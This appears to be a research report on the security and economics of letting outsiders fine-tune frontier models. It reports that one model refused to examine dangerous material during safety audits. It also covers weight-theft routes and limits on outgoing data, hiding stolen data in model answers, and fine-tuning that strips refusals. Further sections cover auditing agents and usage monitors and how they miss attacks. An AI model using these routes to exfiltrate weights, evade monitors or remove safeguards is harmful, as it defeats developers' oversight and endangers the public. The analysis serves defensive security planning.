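RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The last column gives examples of requirements that affect fine-tuning.

| Level | Attackers | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Log access to the weights |
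| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Monitor copies across the company's network |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Keep weights in a few central locations |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Limit outgoing data in hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolate the weights completely, or lock them inside special hardware |

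Private copies make SL3 hard to reach. SL3 requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each new copy of the full weights, which is unrealistic for a service that creates a copy whenever a customer finishes a training job. A hundred private replicas of the example model also occupy a hundred eight-GPU machines, and someone could misconfigure any of them.

Loading copies on demand reduces the number of machines needed but creates more traffic. If a hundred customers each load a one-terabyte copy once every working day, the network carries about 2,200 such transfers a month, and a thief's transfer would be hard to pick out among them. LoRA adapters make theft easier to detect, as well as reducing the cost of serving, because the base weights rarely move once they are on the serving machines. The provider can therefore treat any terabyte-sized transfer as an emergency.

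Running the model in another company's cloud could give that company's staff access to the weights. For SL3, RAND recommends using machines that no other organisation shares and a cloud network reserved for sensitive data. It suspects that standard cloud services can't meet SL4, since the weights would need at least a dedicated room. A developer that already serves its model through a cloud partner has accepted much of this risk, and adding customers' adapters there increases it only slightly. Placing the model in each customer's own cloud account would increase the risk much more, because every customer's administrators would control machines that hold the weights.

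Supporting outsiders can also increase the risk from the developer's own staff, because an engineer who investigates a customer's failed training job may need access to the machines that hold the weights. At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights, give 50 direct access on an isolated network, and give 100 access through a system that limits how much data they can take out. The experts disagreed about these numbers. Some said weights can't be secure unless only a few dozen people have access, while others considered such a reduction unnecessary or impossible.

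Support work can also reveal sensitive knowledge even when no files leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some of the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. RAND considers these insights harder to protect than weights because they are scattered across code, documents and people's heads. An engineer who explains to an evaluator why a new architecture needs special adapter code may disclose this kind of knowledge.

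The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies that sign up to its main security commitment promise "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for models that pose systemic risks. The commitment doesn't use RAND's levels. It lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A company that stores a full copy of the model for each of a hundred customers would presumably have to protect every copy for that long.

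The commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption could matter because a company might offer fine-tuning only on an older model that open-weight models have surpassed. Stealing that model's weights would then give attackers little that they couldn't already get.

### When a third party's access fails

According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024. RAND cites reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Both companies had given copies to selected outsiders before the leaks, which shows how hard it is to control a full copy after handing it over.

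Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos model capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks and offered it only to selected partners. According to Fortune (2026), Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to the model in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced it. They apparently used the model without stealing its weights. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had access to some of Anthropic's systems.

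The group still had to find the model. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says they guessed its online location from the way Anthropic had named earlier models, which they had learned from a data breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that handles data for AI developers. Mercor's attackers had got in through a compromised open-source tool, so weak security at one supplier helped people misuse another supplier's access.

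The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group could also use several other unreleased Anthropic models, according to Bloomberg's source. Anthropic said it was investigating, and there was no indication at that point that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment. These details come mainly from Bloomberg's reporting.

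If the account is right, it matters for evaluators as well as contractors. The group learned about unreleased models and used a restricted one without copying any weights, so protecting the weight files would not have stopped them. If the stolen access had included fine-tuning, they could also have changed the model's behaviour. Tying each login to a particular person and device, and giving unreleased models names that nobody can guess, would help protect against this kind of intrusion. RAND's SL3 also requires suppliers with access to sensitive material to be as secure as the company itself.

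### Limits on outgoing data

Frontier models are so large that a slow outgoing connection can protect them from theft. Sending the example model's 1 terabyte of weights takes 22 hours at 100 megabits per second but 93 days at 1 megabit per second, which gives the provider much more time to notice. The provider can cap the speed in software or, more securely, with cables or devices that can't transmit any faster. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic limits outgoing data.

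Sending text takes little bandwidth. The eight-GPU replica of the example model can write at most about 13,800 tokens per second. At four bytes per token, that is 0.44 megabits per second, so a limit of 1 megabit per second would not slow users who only want text. If the service also returned the 20 most likely alternatives for every token, at eight bytes each, the replica would need about 18 megabits per second. An attacker could copy the weights out over a connection that fast in about five days. Returning token probabilities therefore weakens the bandwidth limit as a defence, even if the probabilities reveal nothing about the weights.

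For SL4, RAND suggests a much stricter limit. The data leaving a protected group of machines in a year should not exceed about 5% of the size of the weights. For the example model, this is 50 gigabytes a year, or roughly 400 tokens per second. Different users would feel it very differently:

| Use | Average tokens per second | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One customer with a million tokens a day | 12 | 3% |
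| A hundred such customers on one replica | 1,160 | 290% |
| A replica running at full speed | 13,800 | 3,500% |

At this limit, an evaluator would need about seven hours to receive 10 million tokens, or 40 megabytes of text. The limit therefore suits a private copy or an evaluation before release, but not a busy shared service. This may explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about limiting outgoing data. Some called it extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others called it ineffective and severely harmful to that work.

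Adapters are harder to send over a slow connection. A 1-gigabyte adapter takes 2.2 hours at 1 megabit per second. If a hundred customers each downloaded a new one every week, each week's downloads would take more than nine days, so the provider would have to loosen the limit or keep the adapters on its servers. For reinforcement learning, a provider would have to put the training and serving machines behind the same barrier, because waiting 2.2 hours after every update would make training impractically slow.

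The limit also protects small files poorly, since an adapter downloads quickly. A thief who can't wait 93 days for the base model may settle for a customer's adapter, and could steal an encryption key or a description of the architecture in seconds.

Brown and colleagues estimate that compressing a model's weights could cut the time needed to steal them from months to days, although they tested their full method only on models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. RAND had already advised companies to assume that a model's useful size is at least ten times smaller than its files, which would reduce the 93 days to about nine or fewer.

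A provider that gives evaluators individual quotas also needs a limit on their combined total, because small allowances add up. For researchers who run arbitrary code near the weights, RAND suggests a total limit of less than 1% of the weights per year, or 10 gigabytes for the example model. It also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte per researcher per month, which would let one person take out 12 gigabytes a year and fifty people take out 600 gigabytes a year.

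Companies can also check whether a server's answers are ones the model would really have produced, which makes it harder to hide stolen data in them. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a test that a company can apply after every answer while keeping the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen level. In trials on four models, the test quickly detected the cruder attempts to hide data but missed some slow, careful ones within 250 answers. The paper concludes that such checks could slow down the theft of a whole model enough to matter, but can't prevent the theft of small secrets, because a server that answers customers always has to send something out.

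### Encrypted hardware

Encryption normally protects weights in storage and on the network, but a GPU has to decrypt them before it can use them. Someone who controls the machine can then try to read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware.

The owner of the weights encrypts them and sends them to the machine. The hardware then produces a signed statement of which software it is running. If the statement matches software that the owner has approved, the protected part of the hardware receives the key to decrypt the weights. The approved software runs the model and returns only its answers, while the machine's operating system and administrators can read only encrypted data. A company could then place its model in a partner's cloud without having to trust the partner's staff as much.

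RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting weights, although the GPU version wasn't yet ready for production. Gaps remained in 2026, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from frontier AI companies. It reports that the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs depends on the machine's CPU instead of being controlled by the GPU itself, and that the makers of commercial systems don't claim to protect against physical attacks. The second gap is a serious weakness in a partner's data centre, because the partner's own staff have the easiest physical access.

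The running cost depends on how much the encryption slows the machines. A 10% loss of speed would raise the monthly cost for each of the hundred adapter customers from $311 to about $346 if their shared replica were already full. A customer with light traffic on a private replica would pay nothing extra, because the replica is idle most of the time.

Confidential computing also restricts how outsiders can train the model. The owner has to approve the software in advance, so customers can't run their own programs next to the weights. A managed fine-tuning API meets this condition because the provider writes all the training code. A low-level training API also meets it if only a small set of fixed operations runs on the protected machines and the customer's own program runs elsewhere.

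Thiergart and colleagues warn that even when each operation is approved separately, current systems don't prevent an attacker from combining several permitted operations to extract data that no single operation would release. The more freely customers can combine operations, the harder it is for a provider to rule this out.

At the highest security level, outsiders may lose access altogether. The network in the draft SL5 standard has no external connections, and fine-tuning takes place in isolated areas inside it. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company whose AI systems do most of its research, which makes using the model internally worth more than selling access to it. RAND describes an alternative: special hardware that would hold the weights permanently and allow only inference and limited fine-tuning. Outsiders could then keep using the model, but RAND knew of no such hardware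 in 2024.

### Training without access to the weights

Redwood Research argued in October 2025 that low-level training APIs could solve a large security problem inside AI companies. It guesses that 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at frontier companies use scripts on machines that can read the weights. Such a researcher could save a copy of the weights and move it out in pieces, and the large files might not look suspicious because machine-learning research produces many of them. The researcher could also train or run the model without anyone monitoring it.

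With an API like Tinker, the same researcher would never handle the weights and would have to break into the API's servers to steal them. Redwood thinks defending those servers would be far easier than stopping researchers with direct access from misusing the weights. The design could also support full fine-tuning, although the company would then lose the savings from batching several users' adapters.

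Some work would still need direct access to the weights. Redwood's main example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, at least when researchers need the most capable models. Engineers who improve pretraining or speed can often work with small models or early, less capable versions. Redwood also concedes that the API might use hardware less efficiently, because data has to travel back and forth over the network. But it thinks the company would benefit even if 10% of researchers still needed the weights, because its security team could concentrate on those few.

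Redwood's argument is strongest for employees who can already copy the weights, because any API is safer than letting them do that. A low-level API would give new ways to interact with the model to outsiders who can now only send prompts or upload data to a managed service, which would increase the risk to the weights, even if only slightly.

RAND had proposed something similar for SL3 in 2024, with separate operations for the forward and backward passes, but only for trusted researchers. It warned that an interface that lets users choose any loss function could leak the weights through the results it returns. Tinker's record is not evidence of how serious this danger is, because anyone can download the weights of the models Tinker serves. A provider with secret weights could offer all customers a few fixed loss functions and reserve custom ones for researchers whose identity it has checked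 and whose requests it monitors.

Protecting the weights doesn't limit what users can train the model to do. Redwood says it is unclear whether a company can stop, or even detect, users who secretly use such an API to train a model to behave badly.

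## Checking what customers train the model to do

A company can keep its weights secret and still lose control of how a tuned model behaves. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a model learns to refuse the same way it learns everything else, so customers can undo this training with further training, either on purpose or by accident.

*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, summarises an early demonstration by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues. In 2023 they paid less than $0.20 to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples. The tuned model then complied with most harmful requests, including requests for malware, which the team had never trained it to write. Ten examples is also the smallest training file OpenAI accepts, according to its customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*.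 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on popular, entirely harmless datasets also weakened refusals, though less.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured accidental damage. They trained two openly available models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and tested them with harmful requests. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

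| Training | Harmful requests answered | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The last row is more worrying than the results for full fine-tuning. After LoRA training on 5,000 examples, the model answered almost half of the harmful requests but kept most of its general knowledge, so a customer who tested it only on ordinary work would have no reason to suspect a problem. The results for full fine-tuning also look alarming, but that training damaged the model's general knowledge so much that a customer would probably notice and start again.

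LoRA may have done well with 100 examples partly because its learning rate was too low for it to learn as much as full fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues used four times the rate they used for full fine-tuning, while Thinking Machines found that LoRA needs about ten times the rate to learn equally well. The damage also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-7B answered 7.3% of harmful requests before training and only 9.1% after LoRA training on 5,000 examples. Guo and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and they leave open whether much larger ones are as fragile.

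Extra safety training beforehand didn't prevent the damage. One version of Llama was trained on roughly 10,000 additional refusals and answered none of the harmful requests, but after full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples it answered 59.6%. Choosing the data carefully didn't prevent it either. Guo and colleagues picked the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety training, and the original Llama still answered 53% or 67% of the harmful requests, depending on the selection method.

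They argue that the tuned model still recognises a harmful request, but that training has disturbed the last layers, which turn that recognition into a refusal. The best evidence is that when the team made the heavily safety-trained version begin its answers with an apology, its rate of harmful answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% without any change to the weights. The team also copied the final layer's output from the original model into the tuned one, which removed 96.9% of the difference between them. This is weaker evidence, because almost nothing happens in a model after its final layer, so the copy would restore refusals wherever the damage was.

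### Identity and contract

Before any training, the provider's first check is to ask who the customer is and what the model is for. A contract can forbid harmful uses, and verifying identity makes it harder for a banned customer to return under another name. Providers can also give some customers more freedom based on who they are. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide to its monitoring, mentions a programme through which life-science researchers can apply for less restricted access.

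Identity checks deter people who don't want the provider to know who they are. They don't help with stolen accounts, or with an honest customer whose training accidentally weakens the model's refusals. The provider can also approve a company without knowing what each person there will do. One of the people who reportedly used Claude Mythos without permission worked for an Anthropic contractor. The provider pays for most of this check once per customer instead of once per job. The main cost is probably lost business, because a small company that wants to try fine-tuning for an afternoon may not want to wait for approval.

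### Screening the training data

Next, the provider looks for harmful content in the training data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic scan for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the scan finds content above a fixed level of severity, the job fails and the customer pays nothing. Scanning 10 million tokens would cost the provider about $3 in computation if it used the example model itself as the filter, and much less with a smaller model.

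Screening catches customers who upload openly harmful examples, but determined users have got harmful training data past providers' filters. Screening also doesn't prevent accidental damage, because a dataset like Alpaca contains no harmful examples for a filter to flag.

Filters also flag a lot of harmless text. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran OpenAI's moderation filter on datasets built to produce harmful models. It flagged nothing in most of them, but it flagged 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer, an ordinary public dataset, including a passage of general reflections on death.

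Some honest customers need examples that a filter rejects. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked Microsoft for help because its scan had found violence in a classifier's training data, and the classifier needed those examples. Ayala's organisation already had permission to change the content filters on its deployed models, but the training check still rejected the data.

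In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that OpenAI had rejected clean data as unsafe without explaining why. Another complained that a dataset could pass one month and fail the next. Outsiders can't verify that the data was clean. A provider has some reason to be vague, since a precise explanation would also help people get around the filter, but without one, an honest customer doesn't know what to fix.

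### Adding safety examples

The provider can also try to preserve refusals by adding its own examples of the model refusing harmful requests. Guo and colleagues added these after the customer's training instead of mixing them into the customer's data. Ten safety examples reduced harmful answers to 0% after full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. If each of the 50 has 500 tokens and the model sees it five times, the extra computation for the example model costs about 11 cents.

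This repair is the cheapest remedy for accidental damage, but it can change the model the customer paid for. Most general test scores stayed about the same afterward, although one version of Llama lost 10.6 points on a reading test. More elaborate methods can lower scores more. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that LoRA training on school mathematics substantially weakened refusals in two models, and it proposes a training method that preserves refusals better. In a separate test with harmful training data, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.5% on school mathematics with that method and 72.5% with ordinary LoRA.

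Safety examples are a much weaker defence against a customer who wants to remove the model's refusals. Guo and colleagues tested their repair only after harmless training, and a malicious customer can train against refusals with far more than 50 examples. With a low-level training API, the customer writes the training loop, so the provider would have to apply the repair after the customer's training and then block any further training. Some customers, such as researchers who study what happens without refusals, have good reasons to remove them.

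Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of attacks and defences in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* and found that a defence at one stage of fine-tuning rarely works against attacks at another. So a provider that has screened the data and added safety examples still needs to test the finished model.

### Testing the tuned model

OpenAI tests every finished model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, sexual content and advice on illicit acts. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and doesn't charge for the training if the model fails. A provider with this policy would lose about $86 on each failed one-hour LoRA job for the example model, or $648 with full fine-tuning.

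The test itself costs little. Suppose the provider tests the model with 330 harmful requests, the number in the benchmark that Guo and colleagues used, and each answer is 1,000 tokens long. On a private replica of the example model, generating the answers would cost about $1 at the upper-limit speed, or $5 at a fifth of that speed.

Such a test works well for detecting accidental damage, because it directly measures whether the model still refuses. It can miss a model that behaves well on standard questions but badly in situations they don't cover, as well as harms that nobody put on the list. For instance, none of OpenAI's 13 categories mentions copyright, yet *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a writing task made them reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning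 data. That figure counts every matching run of at least five words over 100 attempts per passage.

Safety tests can also reject harmless models. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that they had retrained a model with the same settings on data that had passed before, and the new model failed. The data contained requests for data analysis and plans for carrying them out. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem, which suggests the test was at fault.

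### An AI agent as auditor

Egler and colleagues tried to improve on fixed tests by letting an AI agent investigate each job. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, could do the following:

- read individual training examples, and summaries of the whole dataset
- put the same questions to the model before and after fine-tuning
- run the 330 harmful requests, adapting them to anything suspicious in the data
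- write and run short programs.

The auditor decided when to stop investigating, then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider chooses the score at which it blocks a model. Egler and colleagues used Sonnet 4 as the auditor because the safeguards on Opus 4, a more capable model, made it refuse to examine some of the dangerous material that an audit involves.

The team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make eight harmful models, based on published attacks, and five harmless ones. The agent audited each model 20 times, which gave 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones. It detected the attack in 56.2% of the audits of harmful models when it had all its tools and a threshold that gave a 1% false-positive rate. It caught every type of attack at least once, but some much more often than others. A skilled attacker would choose a type that the agent usually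 misses, so the detection rate in practice could be lower.

An audit cost about $1 when the agent could only read the training examples and question both models, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning. But this simpler version caught only 20.3% of harmful jobs at the same false-positive rate. The full version costs more, though Egler and colleagues don't say how much. They also had the agent review ten simple audits of the same job before doing a final one. This caught 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false alarms, and must cost at least $10 per job.

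The 1% estimate is very uncertain because it corresponds to one false alarm in 100 audits of only five datasets. The team deliberately included difficult cases, such as text in Kashmiri and examples of insecure code for teaching, so ordinary jobs might cause fewer false alarms. Some of the alarms were also partly justified. For example, the model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes answered harmful requests, although not very coherently. A provider would want to know about such a model even though the customer meant no harm.

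### Ten thousand jobs

Suppose customers submit 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 10 are malicious. At a 1% false-positive rate, the agent with all its tools would flag about 100 of the 9,990 honest jobs and catch an average of 5.6 of the 10 malicious ones. It would therefore flag about 18 honest jobs for every malicious one it caught. The table compares this with a lower threshold for the same agent and with the $1 audit.

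| Auditor and false-positive rate | Malicious jobs caught | Honest jobs flagged | Honest jobs flagged per malicious job caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools, 1% | 5.6 | 100 | 18 |
| All tools, 5% | 6.0 | 500 | 83 |
| Training examples and questions only, 1% | 2.0 | 100 | 49 |

The ratio gets worse if malicious jobs are rarer. If one job in 10,000 were malicious instead of ten, the agent with all its tools would flag about 178 honest customers for each malicious one it caught.

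A provider could have a person review every flagged job before blocking it. If a review takes two hours and costs $100 an hour, the 106 or so flagged jobs in the first row would cost about $21,000, or $2 for each job submitted. An average fine-tune costs $120, so the cost of review shouldn't be a serious obstacle. Treating the hundred honest customers fairly is harder, because they have to wait and perhaps explain confidential data to a stranger.

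Identity checks also matter because detection misses some jobs, and an attacker who gets caught can try again from a new account unless the provider knows who they are. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, at least one of three attempts would escape detection 82% of the time.

### Monitoring in use

The last check begins when people use the model. For GPT-5 and later models, OpenAI sorts requests by risk. If a customer's organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If the requests continue, it cuts off the organisation's access, usually after seven days. Customers can also label each request with an anonymous code for the person who made it, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation. OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual code, so it can't undo a mistaken block.

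A separate monitoring model has an advantage over the tuned model's own refusals because the customer's training can't change it. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini's output filters reduced some of their results even after fine-tuning had brought back the memorised text. But a monitor can miss harmful work spread over many ordinary-looking requests, and it can't check anything if someone steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere. OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning guide lists only GPT-4.1 models, so it isn't clear whether customers' tuned models get the request checks OpenAI describes for GPT-5.

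Monitoring matters even more with a low-level training API. In reinforcement learning, the customer generates text from the adapter after every update, so they are already using the model before there is a finished version to test. These outputs go unchecked unless the provider monitors them as they are generated.

### Costs that LoRA doesn't reduce

LoRA makes training much cheaper but hardly changes the cost of the checks, because the provider still has just as many training examples to screen, test answers to generate and flagged customers to review. It may even increase the total cost of checking by making it cheap to create more models. A hundred adapters can share one replica, but the provider has to test each of them separately.

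The checks also have to start again whenever a customer retrains. A customer who updates an adapter every week submits 52 jobs a year. If each job had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the customer would have a 41% chance of at least one that year. But false alarms would probably be concentrated among customers with unusual data, such as the customer in Ayala's post, and some of them might face one every few weeks.

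The harm from a missed job depends on what the model can do. If the model has little dangerous knowledge, a customer who removes its refusals gets an assistant that writes insults or repeats advice from the internet. If the provider believes the model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, the refusals help keep that ability from people who would misuse it. One of the 4.4 missed jobs could then do more harm than the whole service is worth. Stanford HAI argues that fine-tuning access makes the risks of a private model much closer to those of an open one. That seems right about refusals, but a provider that keeps the weights can still monitor the model and withdraw it.

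A worried provider would gain little by making the auditing agent stricter. With a false-positive rate of 5% instead of 1%, the agent would catch only 0.4 more malicious jobs in every 10,000 and flag 400 more honest ones, or about 1,000 honest jobs for each additional malicious one. The provider would probably do better to let fewer people fine-tune its most capable model, or to offer fine-tuning only on a less capable one.

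## What providers offer and what they charge

OpenAI limits fine-tuning to models well behind its best, and in January 2027 it will stop taking new self-serve jobs. Google, Amazon and Microsoft still sell managed fine-tuning of closed models. Thinking Machines sells training for models as large as the example model, but only models whose weights anyone can download.

### How OpenAI's service is ending

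OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning in August 2023, starting with GPT-3.5. It said that by April 2024 thousands of organisations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models. The company was still recommending fine-tuning to businesses in 2025. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes a 2025 OpenAI report that compared a GPT model to a store-bought suit and fine-tuning to the tailored option.

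Customers could use supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement fine-tuning, or direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. But the choice of models had become narrow by the spring of 2026. OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning listed only GPT-4.1 models, which date from April 2025. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* said reinforcement fine-tuning worked only on o4-mini, a small reasoning model. Eight months after releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI still had no models from the GPT-5 family on its public list of tunable models.

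OpenAI was also steering customers towards untuned models. On 22 April 2026 it announced retirement dates for several tuned ones, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommends an ordinary base model as the replacement for each. A customer with a tuned GPT-4.1 nano, for instance, should move to GPT-5.4 nano. Two weeks later OpenAI announced the end of the whole self-serve service, in stages:

| Date | What changes |
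|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
| 23 October 2026 | Tuned versions of o4-mini, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 stop working |
| 6 January 2027 | Nobody can create a new self-serve job |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini stop working, along with their tuned versions |

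OpenAI said in May that tuned models would keep working until it retired their base models. GPT-4.1 had no retirement date then, and one forum user expected six months' notice. On 14 October, OpenAI gave three months' notice. A customer who trains a model on the last permitted day, 6 January, can use it for eight days.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (Digital Matters, 2026) points out that the October notice gives no reason for the shorter period and leaves customers with no OpenAI base model to retrain on. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity that keeps a retired model running, but it doesn't say whether this includes tuned versions.

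### The reason OpenAI gave

OpenAI explained its decision in an email to developers, which Sawers and NeuralTrust's *Is fine-tuning cheaper than prompting?* both quote. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, and that prompting was "now cheaper and faster", so it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The quoted explanation does not mention security or OpenAI's cost of serving tuned models, and the public notice gives no reason.

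Customers and commentators guessed at other reasons for OpenAI's decision. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, one forum user wondered whether the company wanted to save money, and another thought it had given up on fine-tuning until new data centres provided spare GPUs. The newsletter Latent.Space's *[AINews] The End of Finetuning* (2026) wrote that the decision made sense if there was an extreme shortage of GPUs.

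OpenAI's current prices support its claim that prompting has become cheap. A customer who sends a million requests a month, each with the same 3,000 tokens of instructions and worked examples, would use 3 billion input tokens on that repeated text. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens on 1 December 2026, so the repeated text would cost $6,000 a month at the full rate. But cached input, which is text the service has recently processed and stored, costs only $0.10 per million tokens. If every request could reuse the stored text, the cost would be $300 a month.

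The instructions would also cost $300 without caching on GPT-6 Luna, the cheap model OpenAI recommends as the replacement for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A tuned model that needed no instructions would save the customer at most that $300, and the customer would first have to prepare the data and pay for training.

Prompting is cheap, but it may not produce the behaviour a customer needs. In the thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a user who tunes GPT-4.1 to create characters says that prompts and retrieval (adding relevant documents to each request) don't produce a consistent enough personality. Digital Matters also warns that Luna reasons before answering by default, which can slow it down and use more tokens, although TecAdmin notes that customers can turn this off. OpenAI's reason is therefore plausible for a customer who wants a fixed output format, but less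 so for one who wants a distinctive style.

### What other companies offer

Sawers reports that in May 2026 businesses could still buy managed fine-tuning of Google's Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's AI cloud platform, and of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's equivalent. Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. In all these services the cloud company keeps the tuned model, while Tinker lets customers download theirs.

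| Service | Models customers can tune | Who runs the tuned model | Can customers download it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 models, for active existing customers until 6 January 2027 | OpenAI | No |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini | Google | No |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude | Amazon | No |
| Microsoft Azure | OpenAI models | Microsoft | No |
| Tinker | Open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 | Thinking Machines, or anyone after export | Yes, as an adapter or a merged checkpoint |

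OpenAI's tunable models are far behind its best. OpenAI's *Changelog* listed GPT-6.2 as the latest model in November 2026, nineteen months after the release of the tunable GPT-4.1. The clearest Gemini example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Liu and colleagues fine-tuned in their study of copyrighted books. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reported that Google planned to send ordinary API requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December 2026. Redirecting requests keeps an ordinary customer's software working, but an adapter trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro won't work on the new model because its matrices fit only the model it was trained on.

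A cloud company can retire a model earlier or later than the developer does. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own schedules for Claude, so a Claude model could remain available on them after Anthropic retires it from its own API. On Azure, standard deployments of GPT-4o mini and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o retired on 31 March 2026, more than nine months before OpenAI's own shutdown date, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's support site. A customer who moves to a cloud partner because OpenAI's service is closing should check these dates before paying for any training.

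### Tinker's first year

PYMNTS's *AI Startup Thinking Machines Unveils 'Tinker' to Cut AI Training Costs* reports that Tinker was the first product of Thinking Machines, which the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded. According to Huynh (2026), *Tinker Model Pricing*, the service launched free of charge in October 2025, started charging by usage in November and opened to everyone in December. Huynh works for Beam, which rents out GPUs and competes with Tinker, so his comparisons of the two call for some caution.

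When Thinking Machines ended the waiting list, it also added Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion weights and was then the largest model on the service. The same update let users query a model through an OpenAI-compatible interface while it was still training, which makes it easy to test each stage of the run with software written for OpenAI's models.

Huynh reports that by June 2026 Thinking Machines had retired every model from Tinker's original launch, including the Llama 3 family. Tinker's customers lost less from this than OpenAI's customers will in January, because Tinker's customers can export an adapter in a standard format and run it with vLLM on any machine that holds the public base model. They would still have to rewrite their training programs to run them elsewhere, because those programs depend on Tinker's API.

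Thinking Machines raised most sampling prices by about 50% and most training prices by about 10% on 17 July 2026. Huynh says that it attributed the rise to the growing cost of computing. The table gives his prices for some of the models, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Training, before and after | Sampling, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | $0.40, $0.44 | $0.40, $0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $0.52, $0.74 | $0.44, $0.84 |
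| Qwen3.6-27B | $3.73, $4.10 | $3.73, $5.60 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | $1.07, $1.18 | $0.89, $1.34 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | $6.00, $6.60 | $5.00, $7.50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $4.40, $4.84 | $3.66, $5.49 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was an exception. Its training price rose by 42% and its sampling price by 91%.

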